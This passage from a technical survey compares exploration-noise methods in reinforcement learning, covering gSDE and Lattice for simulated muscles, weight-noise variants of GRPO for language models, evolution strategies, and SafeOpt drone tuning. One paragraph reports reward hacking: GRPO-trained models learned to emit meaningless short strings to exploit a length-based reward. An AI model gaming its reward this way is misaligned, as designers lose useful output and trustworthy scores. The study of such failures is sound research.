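The results on the other tasks are less one-sided. On Ant, parameter noise came within 5% of the best return with little more than half the continuity cost of gSDE with n = 8. On Walker2D, parameter noise was as smooth as using no noise, and its return was 2% below the best. Independent noise had the highest average return on HalfCheetah, although gSDE with n = 64 was well within the margin of error. Holding the noise for longer made gSDE smoother in every task but lowered its return on Ant.

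The results also depend on the learning algorithm. With PPO, gSDE beat independent noise on all four tasks, for example by 2508 to 1622 on Hopper. But the PPO runs with independent noise used settings from the original PPO paper, so some of the gap may come from tuning. With TD3, gSDE had a lower average return than independent noise on three of the four tasks.

An independent test by López and Cruz in 2026 was much less favourable to gSDE. They trained SAC on four simulated manipulation tasks, three with a robot arm and one with a robot hand, using 30 seeds for each kind of noise. gSDE reduced jerk to 44% of the level with white noise, but it learned more slowly than all 49 other noise schedules and ended with the lowest success rate. Red noise reduced jerk further, to 32%, and learned somewhat faster than white noise. López and Cruz kept each gSDE matrix for a whole episode, so they did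 not test the shorter holds that worked best on Ant and Hopper. Their tasks also give a reward only at the goal, unlike the walking tasks, where even an agent without noise makes progress. The results still weaken the case for gSDE as a default, since red noise is simpler and did better on all three measures.

Red noise has not had a test like the one on David's neck. López and Cruz worked only in simulation, and they computed jerk from the commands rather than from measured motion. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) describes time-correlated exploration on physical robots as sensitive to tuning and weakly validated. Its method adds slow disturbances to the reference movement that a humanoid robot follows, rather than adding noise to the motor commands.

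### Muscles that work against each other

gSDE makes noise smoother over time, but it still draws the noise for each motor separately. This can be wasteful in a body with more muscles than joints, as Chiappa, Marin Vargas and colleagues argue in *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Lattice, adds noise to the features themselves, so that the weights of the last layer spread each disturbance over several actuators at once.

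They illustrate the idea with an elbow that has one muscle to extend it and one to flex it. The angular acceleration depends on the difference between the two activations:

acceleration = α (a_e − a_f)

Suppose the policy has learned a_e = 0.5 + Δ and a_f = 0.5 − Δ, where Δ is the remaining angle to the target. Independent noise with variance σ² on each muscle gives the acceleration a variance of

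α² (σ² + σ²) = 2α²σ²

Noise with the same variance on Δ moves the muscles in opposite directions. The difference a_e − a_f equals 2Δ, so the variance becomes

α² · 4σ² = 4α²σ²

Each muscle's activation varies as much as before, but the elbow's acceleration has twice the variance. With independent noise, half of the variance goes into tensing or relaxing both muscles together, which does not turn the joint.

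Chiappa and colleagues checked this on a simulated arm with three flexors and three extensors. The network had learned to use the muscles in each group together, and noise on its features moved the elbow more than independent noise of equal strength on the muscles did.

This correlation can make a constraint violation less likely or more likely. In the elbow example, the two activations always add up to 1, so noise on Δ could never break a limit on their sum. Suppose instead that the limit is a1 + a2 ≤ 1, as before, with a mean action of (0.4, 0.4) and a standard deviation of 0.3 on each coordinate. If a single shared disturbance pushes the coordinates in opposite directions, the sum stays at 0.8 and the policy never breaks the limit. If it pushes both the same way, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the policy breaks the limit about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for independent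 noise. Lattice takes these directions from the policy's weights, which reflect the task but may not reflect the limit.

### The density with correlated actuators

Lattice combines noise on the features with separate noise on the action:

a = W(x + ε_x) + ε_a

If both kinds of noise are Gaussian with diagonal covariances Σ_x and Σ_a, the action is Gaussian with mean Wx and covariance

C = W Σ_x Wᵀ + Σ_a

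The first term usually has entries off the diagonal, and these are the correlations between actuators. For an action with N coordinates, the log-density is

log π(a|s) = −½ [ N log 2π + log |C| + (a − Wx)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − Wx) ]

The version printed in the paper omits the inverse on C. For the elbow, take a variance of 0.09 for the noise on Δ and 0.01 for the separate noise on each muscle. Then

C = [ 0.10, −0.09 ; −0.09, 0.10 ]

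A deviation of (0.2, −0.2) turns the joint and has about 44 times the density of (0.2, 0.2), which only tenses both muscles. Without the inverse, the formula would wrongly give (0.2, 0.2) the higher density.

Without the separate noise ε_a, every action here would lie on a single line and C would have no inverse. C can also lack an inverse in large networks when many features are zero, so the implementation can add a small constant to its diagonal.

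As in gSDE, Lattice makes both covariances depend on the features, and holding the noise for several steps correlates the actions across those steps. It draws new noise matrices every T steps. Without the feature noise, Lattice reduces to gSDE. The extra matrix calculations make training about 20–30% slower. The implementation limits the variance of the feature noise, which prevents extreme settings but does not bound any single action.

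### Results on the humanoid and the simulated hand

In PyBullet's Humanoid task, SAC with independent noise earned an average return of 2122 over five seeds. The best version of gSDE reached 2460, and the best version of Lattice reached 2901. Lattice's return was therefore 18% higher than gSDE's and 37% higher than with independent noise, although the abstract gives 18% as the gain over independent noise. Lattice reached 2742 even when it drew new noise at every step, so most of the improvement does not need smoothness over time. On the four smaller bodies, Lattice and gSDE did about equally well.

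The muscle experiments used MyoSuite, a library of simulated arms and hands, with PPO and five seeds per task. The table gives the share of time steps in which the policy met its target.

| Task | Independent noise | gSDE, held 4 steps | Lattice, new noise every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow pose | 95% | 84% | 94% |
| Finger pose | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| Hand pose | 54% | 24% | 42% |
| Finger reach | 20% | 22% | 33% |
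| Hand reach | 52% | 21% | 54% |
| Rotating two balls (Baoding) | 40% | 26% | 44% |
| Turning a die | 33% | 20% | 48% |
| Turning a pen | 16% | 42% | 29% |

Independent noise did best in the pose tasks, where the policy must bring each joint to its own target angle. Coordinated noise makes it harder to try out the joints separately. Lattice's clearest gains were in the finger-reaching and die tasks, while its leads in the hand-reaching and two-ball tasks are within the margin of error. It also used less muscle energy than independent noise in all five reaching and object tasks. In the two-ball task, for example, it used 0.04 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.08 for independent noise. Chiappa and colleagues suggest that correlated noise avoids tensing opposing muscles at the same time, so that the policy does not have to learn to compensate.

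On the pen task, the better method depended on the rest of the set-up. With PPO, gSDE beat Lattice by 42% to 29%. In a repeat with SAC, three seeds and noise held for a whole episode, Lattice reached 59% and gSDE 17%.

With PPO, holding Lattice's noise for four steps instead of one lowered the success rate in seven of the eight tasks, and longer holds did even worse. With SAC, holding noise for whole episodes gave the best result on Humanoid. This fits the concern about likelihoods, since only PPO relies on the likelihoods of the actions it took, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

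All of these experiments ran in simulation, and none counted constraint violations. Lower energy use is not evidence of safer training either, because a movement that takes little energy can still break a limit. Lattice and independent noise also used similar amounts of energy at the start of training and diverged later.

### A body with 700 muscles

If correlated noise helps because bodies have more muscles than joints, the benefit should be large in a whole human body. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated body with 700 muscles that learns to follow recorded human movements. It measures how long training takes to reach a fixed score on movements left out of training.

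Every muscle activation must stay between 0 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with clipping needed 13.7 minutes. Independent noise from a Beta distribution, which never leaves that range, needed 8.7 minutes, and a version of Lattice, which correlates noise across muscles, needed 8.9. When the researchers halved the rate at which the policy acts, Beta noise needed 6.3 minutes and Lattice needed 6.4. Correlating the noise made almost no difference once it stayed within the limits.

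He and colleagues trace much of the slowdown to clipping. When a muscle should be nearly inactive, clipping removes the negative noise and keeps the positive noise, so the average activation rises. About a quarter of a trained policy's outputs were activations below 0.05. These averaged 0.0185 before noise and clipping, and 0.050 after. The body therefore tensed opposing muscles all the time, which the policy would never have done without the noise. Beta noise keeps the average activation at the policy's output. It also varies less near the limits, so He and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to removing the bias.

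Their version of Lattice used a fixed noise scale and drew new noise at every step, so it tested the correlation between muscles but not the learned scale or the smoothness over time. It also applied the noise before a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This kept every activation within its limits, which the original Lattice does not guarantee.

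## Weight noise in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. This random draw is a form of action noise, and it is how language models normally explore during training.

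Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and each earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

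If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO uses these advantages in the policy gradient and limits the importance ratio as PPO does. If all 16 answers fail, as can happen on hard questions, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why temperature cannot reorder tokens

The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

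p_i ∝ exp(logit_i / T)

Weight noise can change which logit is larger because it shifts each logit by a different amount, whereas dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order. For example, if two tokens have logits 2.0 and 1.8, and weight noise shifts the first by −0.15 and the second by +0.15, the logits become 1.85 and 1.95, so the second token now has the larger one.

| | First token | Second token |
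|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Temperature 2 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Temperature 1, shifted logits | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The differences are small for one token but compound over a long answer. If a solution requires the second token at 20 such points, a temperature of 2 makes the solution about 3 times as likely as before. The shifted logits make it about 22 times as likely, provided the noise shifts them in the same direction at all 20 points.

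High temperatures also raise the probability of nonsense. Suppose the vocabulary holds 50,000 other tokens with logits of −15. Their combined probability is 0.1% at temperature 1 and about 12% at temperature 1.4. At the higher temperature, an answer of several hundred tokens would contain dozens of them.

### PSN-GRPO: a noisy model writes, a clean model learns

*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach of Plappert and colleagues to GRPO. Its method, PSN-GRPO, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a copy of the model's weights, uses that copy to generate eight answers to every question in a batch, and then updates the clean weights with GRPO.

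The noisy model and the clean model assign different probabilities to the same token, so the update needs an importance ratio. Both probabilities are exact, because a perturbed language model is still an ordinary network with a softmax at the end. PSN-GRPO multiplies each token's term in the training objective by

w = min( π_clean(token) / π_noisy(token), C ), with C = 10

In the example above, the second token has a ratio of 0.45/0.525, or 0.86. The cap applies only when the clean model gives a token more than ten times the probability that the noisy model gave it. It stops a few such tokens from dominating the update, but introduces some bias.

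The ratio has no lower limit. If the noisy model gave a token a probability of 50% and the clean model gives it 0.1%, the weight is 0.002, and the clean model learns almost nothing from it directly. The correction therefore most heavily discounts tokens that only the noise made likely. It is also approximate, because it treats each token separately and ignores that the preceding text came from the noisy model too. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, and even if each ratio were 0.99, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 0.00004.

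Bai and colleagues tried two ways of adapting σ. The first follows the 2017 scale rule, with a target KL divergence of 0.03 between the noisy and clean models. It reacts one batch late, so a batch of hard questions can set the noise for a batch of easy ones. In the second, the clean model first writes two trial answers per question. If the answers are more alike and the model is more confident than usual, σ rises by 1%; otherwise it falls by about 1%. This method reduces training speed by about 8% and doesn't measure how far the noisy model has moved from the clean one. In both cases σ stays within 20% of its starting value, so the designer's initial choice still largely determines the amount of noise.

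### What a score over 256 attempts measures

The main measure for PSN-GRPO is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training method | pass@2 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| PSN-GRPO, fixed σ of 0.004 | 43.6% | 77.1% |
| PSN-GRPO, delayed adaptation | 42.5% | 75.1% |
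| PSN-GRPO, adaptation from trial answers | 44.1% | 79.5% |

The capped ratio contributes much of the gain. In a separate comparison, PSN-GRPO scored 76.9% at pass@256 with the ratio and 74.3% without it. The lower score is slightly below GRPO's 74.7%, although Bai and colleagues say PSN-GRPO does better than GRPO from 16 attempts upwards even without the ratio.

Pass@256 is sensitive to rare successes. The researchers estimated it from 300 answers per question, and a single correct answer among the 300 gives a question 85% of full credit. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, that adds 2.8 points to the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes may be lucky guesses. The paper also reports both 74.6% and 81.6% as the pass@256 score on AIME 2024 for a fixed σ of 0.004. That 7-point gap is nearly as large as the best version's 9-point lead over GRPO, and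 the tables have no error bars.

The advantage over temperature also comes mostly from AIME 2024. PSN-GRPO beat the best training temperature by 8.9 points on that benchmark, but by only 0.6 on AIME 2025 and 0.1 on AMC 2023. Bai and colleagues argue that weight noise helps most with long answers because it keeps the reasoning consistent. AIME 2024 does have the longest answers, but its 30 problems provide most of the support for this argument.

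More noise tends to raise the success rate over many attempts but lower it for a single attempt. On another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, PSN-GRPO raised pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5% but lowered pass@1, the success rate for a user who asks once, from 33.8% to 31.9%.

### 3PO: a learned amount of noise for each weight

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, by Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, introduces a family of methods called 3PO, for perturbed parameter policy optimization. Instead of one σ for the whole network, 3PO learns one for each weight. An optimizer named IVON keeps a mean m for every weight and draws a perturbed value

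θ̂ = m + σz, with z from a standard Gaussian and σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

Here h estimates how sharply the training loss curves along that weight, and δ is a tiny constant. Weights for which a small change would increase the loss most therefore get the least noise. The designer sets the overall noise level through λ. With the starting value h = 0.001 and λ = 10⁹, σ is 0.001.

The three variants all produce 16 answers per question, but they divide the work differently.

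| Variant | Perturbed models per step | Answers per model and question | Answers compared with each other | Model used for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3PO | 1 | 16 | 16 | The model that wrote them |
| M3PO | 4 | 4 | 4 | Each of the four in turn, averaging the gradients |
| C3PO (chunked) | 4 | 4 | 16 | A fifth, newly drawn |

B3PO uses a single draw of weight noise for a whole step, so one poor draw can affect the entire step. M3PO reduces that risk by using several draws, but it compares each answer only with others from the same model. C3PO pools all 16 answers, which makes a group more likely to contain both successes and failures.

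B3PO and M3PO compute the gradient at the same perturbed weights that generated the answers, so they have no mismatch to correct. C3PO has one, and corrects it more strictly than PSN-GRPO does. It computes the ratio between the whole answer's probabilities under the fifth model and under the model that generated it, and discards the answer if the ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2. A 1,000-token answer leaves that range if its tokens are, on average, just 0.07% more likely under one model than under the other, so the models must stay very close together. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran C3PO without this correction, the reward hardly rose. They could instead have stored the noise and replayed it during the update, but that takes more memory.

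A version that drew new weight noise for every answer and chose tokens without randomness was unstable and scored much worse, so weight noise did not replace token sampling here.

### How large the 3PO gains are

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion weights each and measured pass@1, which is closer to ordinary use than pass@256. They report averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with standard errors.

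| Method | Olmo-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.99 ± 0.51 | 45.37 ± 0.35 |
| B3PO | 42.73 ± 0.48 | 46.19 ± 0.37 |
| M3PO | 43.22 ± 0.49 | 46.39 ± 0.36 |
| C3PO | 44.04 ± 0.46 | 46.88 ± 0.38 |

C3PO scores higher than GRPO by 1.05 points on Olmo-3 and 1.51 on Qwen2.5-Math. If the errors are independent, these differences are about 1.5 and 2.9 standard errors. On Olmo-3, B3PO scores below GRPO and M3PO scores above it, both by much less than the margin of error.

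These standard errors come from eight answers per question by one trained model, so they do not measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated. To check this, the researchers trained Olmo-3 with three random seeds, and C3PO beat GRPO on all three, by 0.89 points on average (p = 0.027). This makes a small gain on Olmo-3 fairly credible, but they did not run the same check on the larger gain for Qwen2.5-Math.

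C3PO also needs careful tuning. On Olmo-3, its score collapsed to zero when it started with about three times as much noise, and was 41.42, below GRPO's, when it started with a third as much. PSN-GRPO tolerated a σ of 0.004, which is more noise than the amount that made C3PO collapse. However, it trained a different model, used one shared perturbation, and by default added noise only to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

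Learning the noise levels seems to matter, but the evidence is puzzling. Replacing C3PO's learned noise with fixed noise of matched size, equal for all weights, cut its average on Olmo-3 to 42.12. Starting from noise levels learned in an earlier training stage gave no benefit, and over 92% of those levels had stayed close to their common starting value.

C3PO is more sample-efficient than GRPO. In a test on programming problems, it matched GRPO's final score after 162 of 270 steps, with the same number of answers per step, and finished at 15.17 against GRPO's 13.77. In the mathematics runs, each C3PO step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step, because the software is built to generate text from one model at a time. At that rate, C3PO would match GRPO's final programming score in 60% of the steps but about 90% of the time.

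### Rounding error as a source of noise

Quantization adds noise to a model's weights as a side effect of saving memory. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds the weight slightly up or down. In *QeRL*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit rounding flattens a model's token probabilities, and they argue that this helps the model explore. They freeze the rounded weights and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights.

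On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight model trained this way scored 88.5% with 4-bit weights in the NVFP4 format and 88.1% with 16-bit weights. For a 3-billion-weight model, the scores were 83.3% and 76.1%. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, scored below 16-bit training on both models. NF4, a third, matched 16-bit training on the smaller model and scored 3.1 points lower on the larger. If rounding noise in itself improved exploration, all three formats should have beaten 16-bit training. NVFP4 may instead preserve the model better in the ways that matter for training.

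Rounding error is also fixed, so it gives only one altered model. Huang and colleagues therefore add random noise that shrinks during training, and fold it into the network's normalization layers so that it needs no extra memory. On harder problems, this raised the average score from 40.5 to 42.0 for a 14-billion-weight model and from 41.4 to 45.6 for a 32-billion-weight model, but lowered it from 37.0 to 36.4 for the 7-billion-weight model.

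### Evolution strategies: no token likelihoods at all

Evolution strategies drop the token-level update altogether. They perturb the weights N times, score each perturbed model, and estimate the gradient of the expected reward as

g = (1 / (Nσ)) Σ_i R_i ε_i

where R_i is the reward of the model with weights θ + σε_i. The estimate uses the likelihood of the weights instead of the tokens. The weights have a Gaussian distribution around θ, and the gradient of its log-density at θ + σε is ε/σ. The model can therefore write its answers without any random sampling, and the method never needs to trace a gradient back through the network.

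In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to search over billions of weights with a population of only 30. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the method beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, it scored 37.3% and GRPO scored at most 14.8%, with the same number of training evaluations.

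A second team, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), did not reproduce this advantage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the same evolution-strategies code but a different implementation of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategies scored 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. GRPO also scored higher in six of the other seven comparisons, mostly by a few points. Both methods scored higher than in the first study, but GRPO improved far more, so the original gap was probably due largely to a weak GRPO baseline.

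Larger populations need perturbations that take less computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGROLL, which replaces a full matrix of noise with the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. On Countdown, EGGROLL reached 35% with a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model, while GRPO reached 23% with the same hardware and time. But EGGROLL generated about eleven times as many answers (1,024 at once for 618 updates, against 64 for 915), so its advantage was in speed rather than sample efficiency. With a 14-billion-weight model, too large for GRPO in the paper's set-up, EGGROLL raised the AIME 2024 score from 13% to 30%.

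This shortcut makes the exact likelihood of the weights impractical to use, because the product of two Gaussian matrices has no convenient density. EGGROLL uses the Gaussian formula instead. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves that the average update is still exact when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, and constructs a case in which the average update moves the weights away from a maximum. The added random error is negligible, at 0.098% of the variance for a matrix of that size. Kaya and Hashemi's own version scores each perturbation once instead of twice. Given equal time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

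### What the experiments measured about staying within bounds

None of these methods guarantees anything about a single answer. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, with or without noise on the weights, so any text remains possible.

In the 3PO experiments, the closest measure of constraint violations is the number of malformed answers, from which the checker cannot extract a result. These often repeat the same words until they reach the length limit. M3PO and C3PO produced fewer malformed answers than GRPO throughout training, while B3PO tended to produce more in the later steps. A baseline that raised the temperature to 1.4 when the answers became too uniform also produced more. These results support the idea that weight noise can vary answers without making them malformed, at least when the noise is small and comes from several draws.

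A well-formed answer can still be harmful. The tests of PSN-GRPO and 3PO cover only mathematics and code, so they don't measure whether weight noise would weaken a safety-tuned model's safeguards.

Qiu and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Their reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a strong enough penalty on KL divergence kept them near the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this in any reported run, even without a penalty. At similar rewards, their KL divergence from the original model was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for GRPO. This may be because evolution strategies optimise the average reward over a neighbourhood of weights, so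 a trick that works only at one exact setting scores badly.

That KL divergence was measured on the task the model had trained for. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also measured changes on other tasks while a model learned four tasks in sequence. Learning mathematics shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats (the unit of KL divergence) with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO. After all four tasks, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also saw performance on another task decline when they trained a model on a single task, Countdown. Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 updates, but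 accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense kept falling and ended about 10% below its best.

Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in weight space barely affect the reward, so the noise in those directions never fully cancels. With step size α, d weights, T updates and a population of N, the total change has a typical length of

α √(dT / N)

In their experiment, α was 0.00075, d about 4 billion, T 400 and N 30, for which the formula gives 173. The measured change was 173.0, compared with 1.84 for GRPO, so almost all of the movement was leftover noise rather than learning. By the same formula, a population 100 times larger would cut the drift to a tenth at the same step size. The large populations that EGGROLL allows could therefore also help a model stay close to its earlier behaviour.

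## Parameter search with a safety guarantee: tuning a quadrotor controller

Evolution strategies learn from one score per perturbed model, and some of the models they try will be bad. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which also learns from one score per trial but tests only parameters that a statistical model rates as safe with high probability. One motivating problem was choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad trial hurts the patient. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) then used a modified version to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone.

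Like evolution strategies, the search needs no action likelihood, because each flight counts as a single evaluation of the controller's parameters.

### Predicting the score of an untested parameter

Let f(a) be the score of a flight with parameters a. The function f is unknown in advance, but similar parameters usually give similar scores. A Gaussian process uses this similarity to predict scores with error bars. It treats the scores at any collection of parameter settings as jointly Gaussian, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly any two scores are correlated. The correlation falls as the distance between their parameters grows, at a rate set by a length scale ℓ that the designer chooses.

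The formulas are short for one parameter and one noise-free measurement. Suppose that before any flight every score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a flight with gain a₀ then scores y. For another gain a, the correlation under a common kernel is

k = exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2ℓ²)

and the prediction for f(a) has mean μ = k·y and standard deviation σ = √(1 − k²). Close to a₀, the prediction is nearly y with almost no uncertainty. Far away, it returns to 0 ± 1, as if the flight had never happened.

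### SafeOpt with one gain

SafeOpt starts from at least one parameter known to be safe. After each trial it computes a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ for every candidate. The safe set consists of the candidates whose lower bound meets the safety threshold h. Within that set, the algorithm looks for two kinds of candidate:

- possible optima, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound found so far
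- possible expanders, which would bring new candidates into the safe set if they scored as high as their upper bound

It then tests whichever of these has the widest interval.

Suppose the threshold is 0, β is 2, the length scale is 1, and the candidate gains are 0.2 apart. The starting gain of 2.0 scores 1.5.

| Gain | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
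| 2.0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2.2 | 1.47 | 0.20 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| 2.4 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 2.15 |
| 2.6 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 2.35 |
| 2.8 | 1.09 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 2.46 |

Gains below 2.0 mirror these values, so the safe set runs from 1.4 to 2.6. Its two ends are the most uncertain, and either could be the optimum. A gain of 2.8 might be better, but its lower bound is negative, so the algorithm is not allowed to try it yet.

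If the algorithm tests 2.6 and gets a score of 1.8, the safe set extends to 3.4, where the lower bound is now 0.22. The algorithm then tests 3.4. If that scores only 0.4, the predicted mean at 3.6 drops just below zero and the search stops expanding in that direction. The best gain then appears to be near 2.4.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the same kind of model without the safe set. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, it would have started with the parameters that had the most uncertain predictions, and those make the drone unstable.

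### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues' original version also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply f can change. It certifies a new candidate a′ if some safe candidate a satisfies

(lower bound at a) − L·|a − a′| ≥ h

Their theorem assumes that this L is correct, that the measurement noise is bounded, that the starting parameters are safe, and that f has a norm of limited size. This norm, the RKHS norm, measures how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel. Let B be an upper bound on its square. The intervals must then extend

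√(2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ))

standard deviations to either side of the mean at trial t. Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, and γ_t is the most information that t trials could give about f.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm finds a parameter whose performance is within ε of the best it can safely reach. A parameter is safely reachable if the algorithm can get to it from the starting set by certifying one neighbour after another as safe. The number of trials needed grows with the number of reachable candidates and with 1/ε².

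The guarantee covers the whole search at once, but its formula gives confidence intervals far too wide to use. With δ = 0.01 and the noise settings from the drone experiment, the intervals at trial 30 would extend at least 400 standard deviations each way, and the safe set would never grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead used intervals that extend 2 standard deviations each way.

### Thirty flights

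An overhead camera system tracked the drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller computed the desired pitch angle from the position error and the velocity, each multiplied by a gain, and SafeOpt tuned these two gains. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the score combined position error, speed, tilt and control effort over five seconds. The researchers set the safety threshold slightly below the score of the initial controller. If they had set it at exactly that score, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains as safe.

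SafeOpt searched among 10,000 parameter combinations, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. None of its 30 trials fell below the threshold. The initial controller was stable but performed poorly, while the final one moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target. The paper shows this improvement as flight paths and doesn't give a percentage. The 30 five-second flights produced two and a half minutes of data, far less than the two hours gSDE needed on the robot neck, although SafeOpt had only two parameters to tune.

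In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), the same team tuned a more aggressive controller and again treated only poor performance as unsafe. Faster reactions improved the score but also amplified sensor noise, and the search ended in a serious crash. The researchers then added a second constraint, modelled with its own Gaussian process, that limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. This time the search stopped expanding before it broke either constraint. They also let the algorithm transfer what it had learned from slow flight to fast flight, and raised the speed on a circular path from 1 to 1.8 m/s while staying within the constraints.

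### Guessing how smooth the function is

With intervals of two standard deviations, a score falls below its lower bound about 2.3% of the time even if the model is right. Over 30 independent trials, this has about a 50% chance of happening at least once. Most such scores would still be above the threshold, but SafeOpt tends to test candidates at the edge of the safe set, where there is little room for error. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the risk per trial, not the risk over the whole search.

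The model may also be wrong. In the one-gain example, reducing the length scale from 1 to 0.5 drops the lower bound at a gain of 2.6 from 0.15 to −1.02. A designer who guessed 1 when the correct value was 0.5 would have tested a gain that is far from safe under the correct model.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how much this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a synthetic function whose norm they knew. SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs when β was fixed at 2. They then computed the intervals from a newer, much tighter formula with δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. No runs failed when they used the true norm, but 1,338 failed when they guessed the norm at a quarter of its true value.

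As far as they know, every earlier implementation had used a guessed β, so the theorem had never covered a real experiment. The drone's 30 safe flights, like the method's other successes, are therefore evidence that the method can work, but the theorem did not guarantee their safety. The newer formula fixes only half of the problem, because it still requires a bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they typically know about a system. Guessing a high bound does not solve this, because it can make the intervals too wide to allow any exploration.

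Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is an algorithm called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If no measurement is off by more than E and f changes by at most L per unit, then a measurement y at a guarantees

f(a′) ≥ y − E − L·|a − a′|

LoSBO tests a′ only if the right-hand side is at least h. With y = 1.5, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, every gain within 0.7 of the tested one is safe. This holds with certainty for any β, so the user can tune β freely to explore faster. The trade-off is that LoSBO is not proven to find the best reachable parameter, though it did well in the paper's experiments.

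LoSBO still depends on the Lipschitz constant L. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this constant because they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. Fiedler and colleagues disagree, arguing that a limit on slope has a plain physical meaning, which is how sensitive the system is to its settings. That seems right for a controller gain, where an engineer may know roughly how much a small change can do. But LoSBO is also unsafe if L is too low.

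Other methods estimate the norm from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. Any such proof has to assume something about the function outside the tested region, because a function can be flat near the starting point and steep further out. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that SafeOpt needs its smoothness assumption because it is designed to allow no violations. The paper's method instead lets the user set a tolerated violation rate, which is more suitable when the robot can survive a fall.

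### More parameters, and safe regions that do not touch

The drone experiment used 100 values for each of two gains. At that resolution, a grid would have 100 million points for four gains and 10²⁰ for ten. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that sensible kernels are hard to choose in high dimensions. Some later methods avoid the grid. One uses a swarm of moving candidates, but its safety is only heuristic. Another searches along random low-dimensional slices and has tuned a particle accelerator. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* works directly with the model's predictions on a continuous range. None of these methods can yet tune a neural network with thousands of weights, and Wendl and colleagues still describe safe Bayesian optimization as limited to a few parameters.

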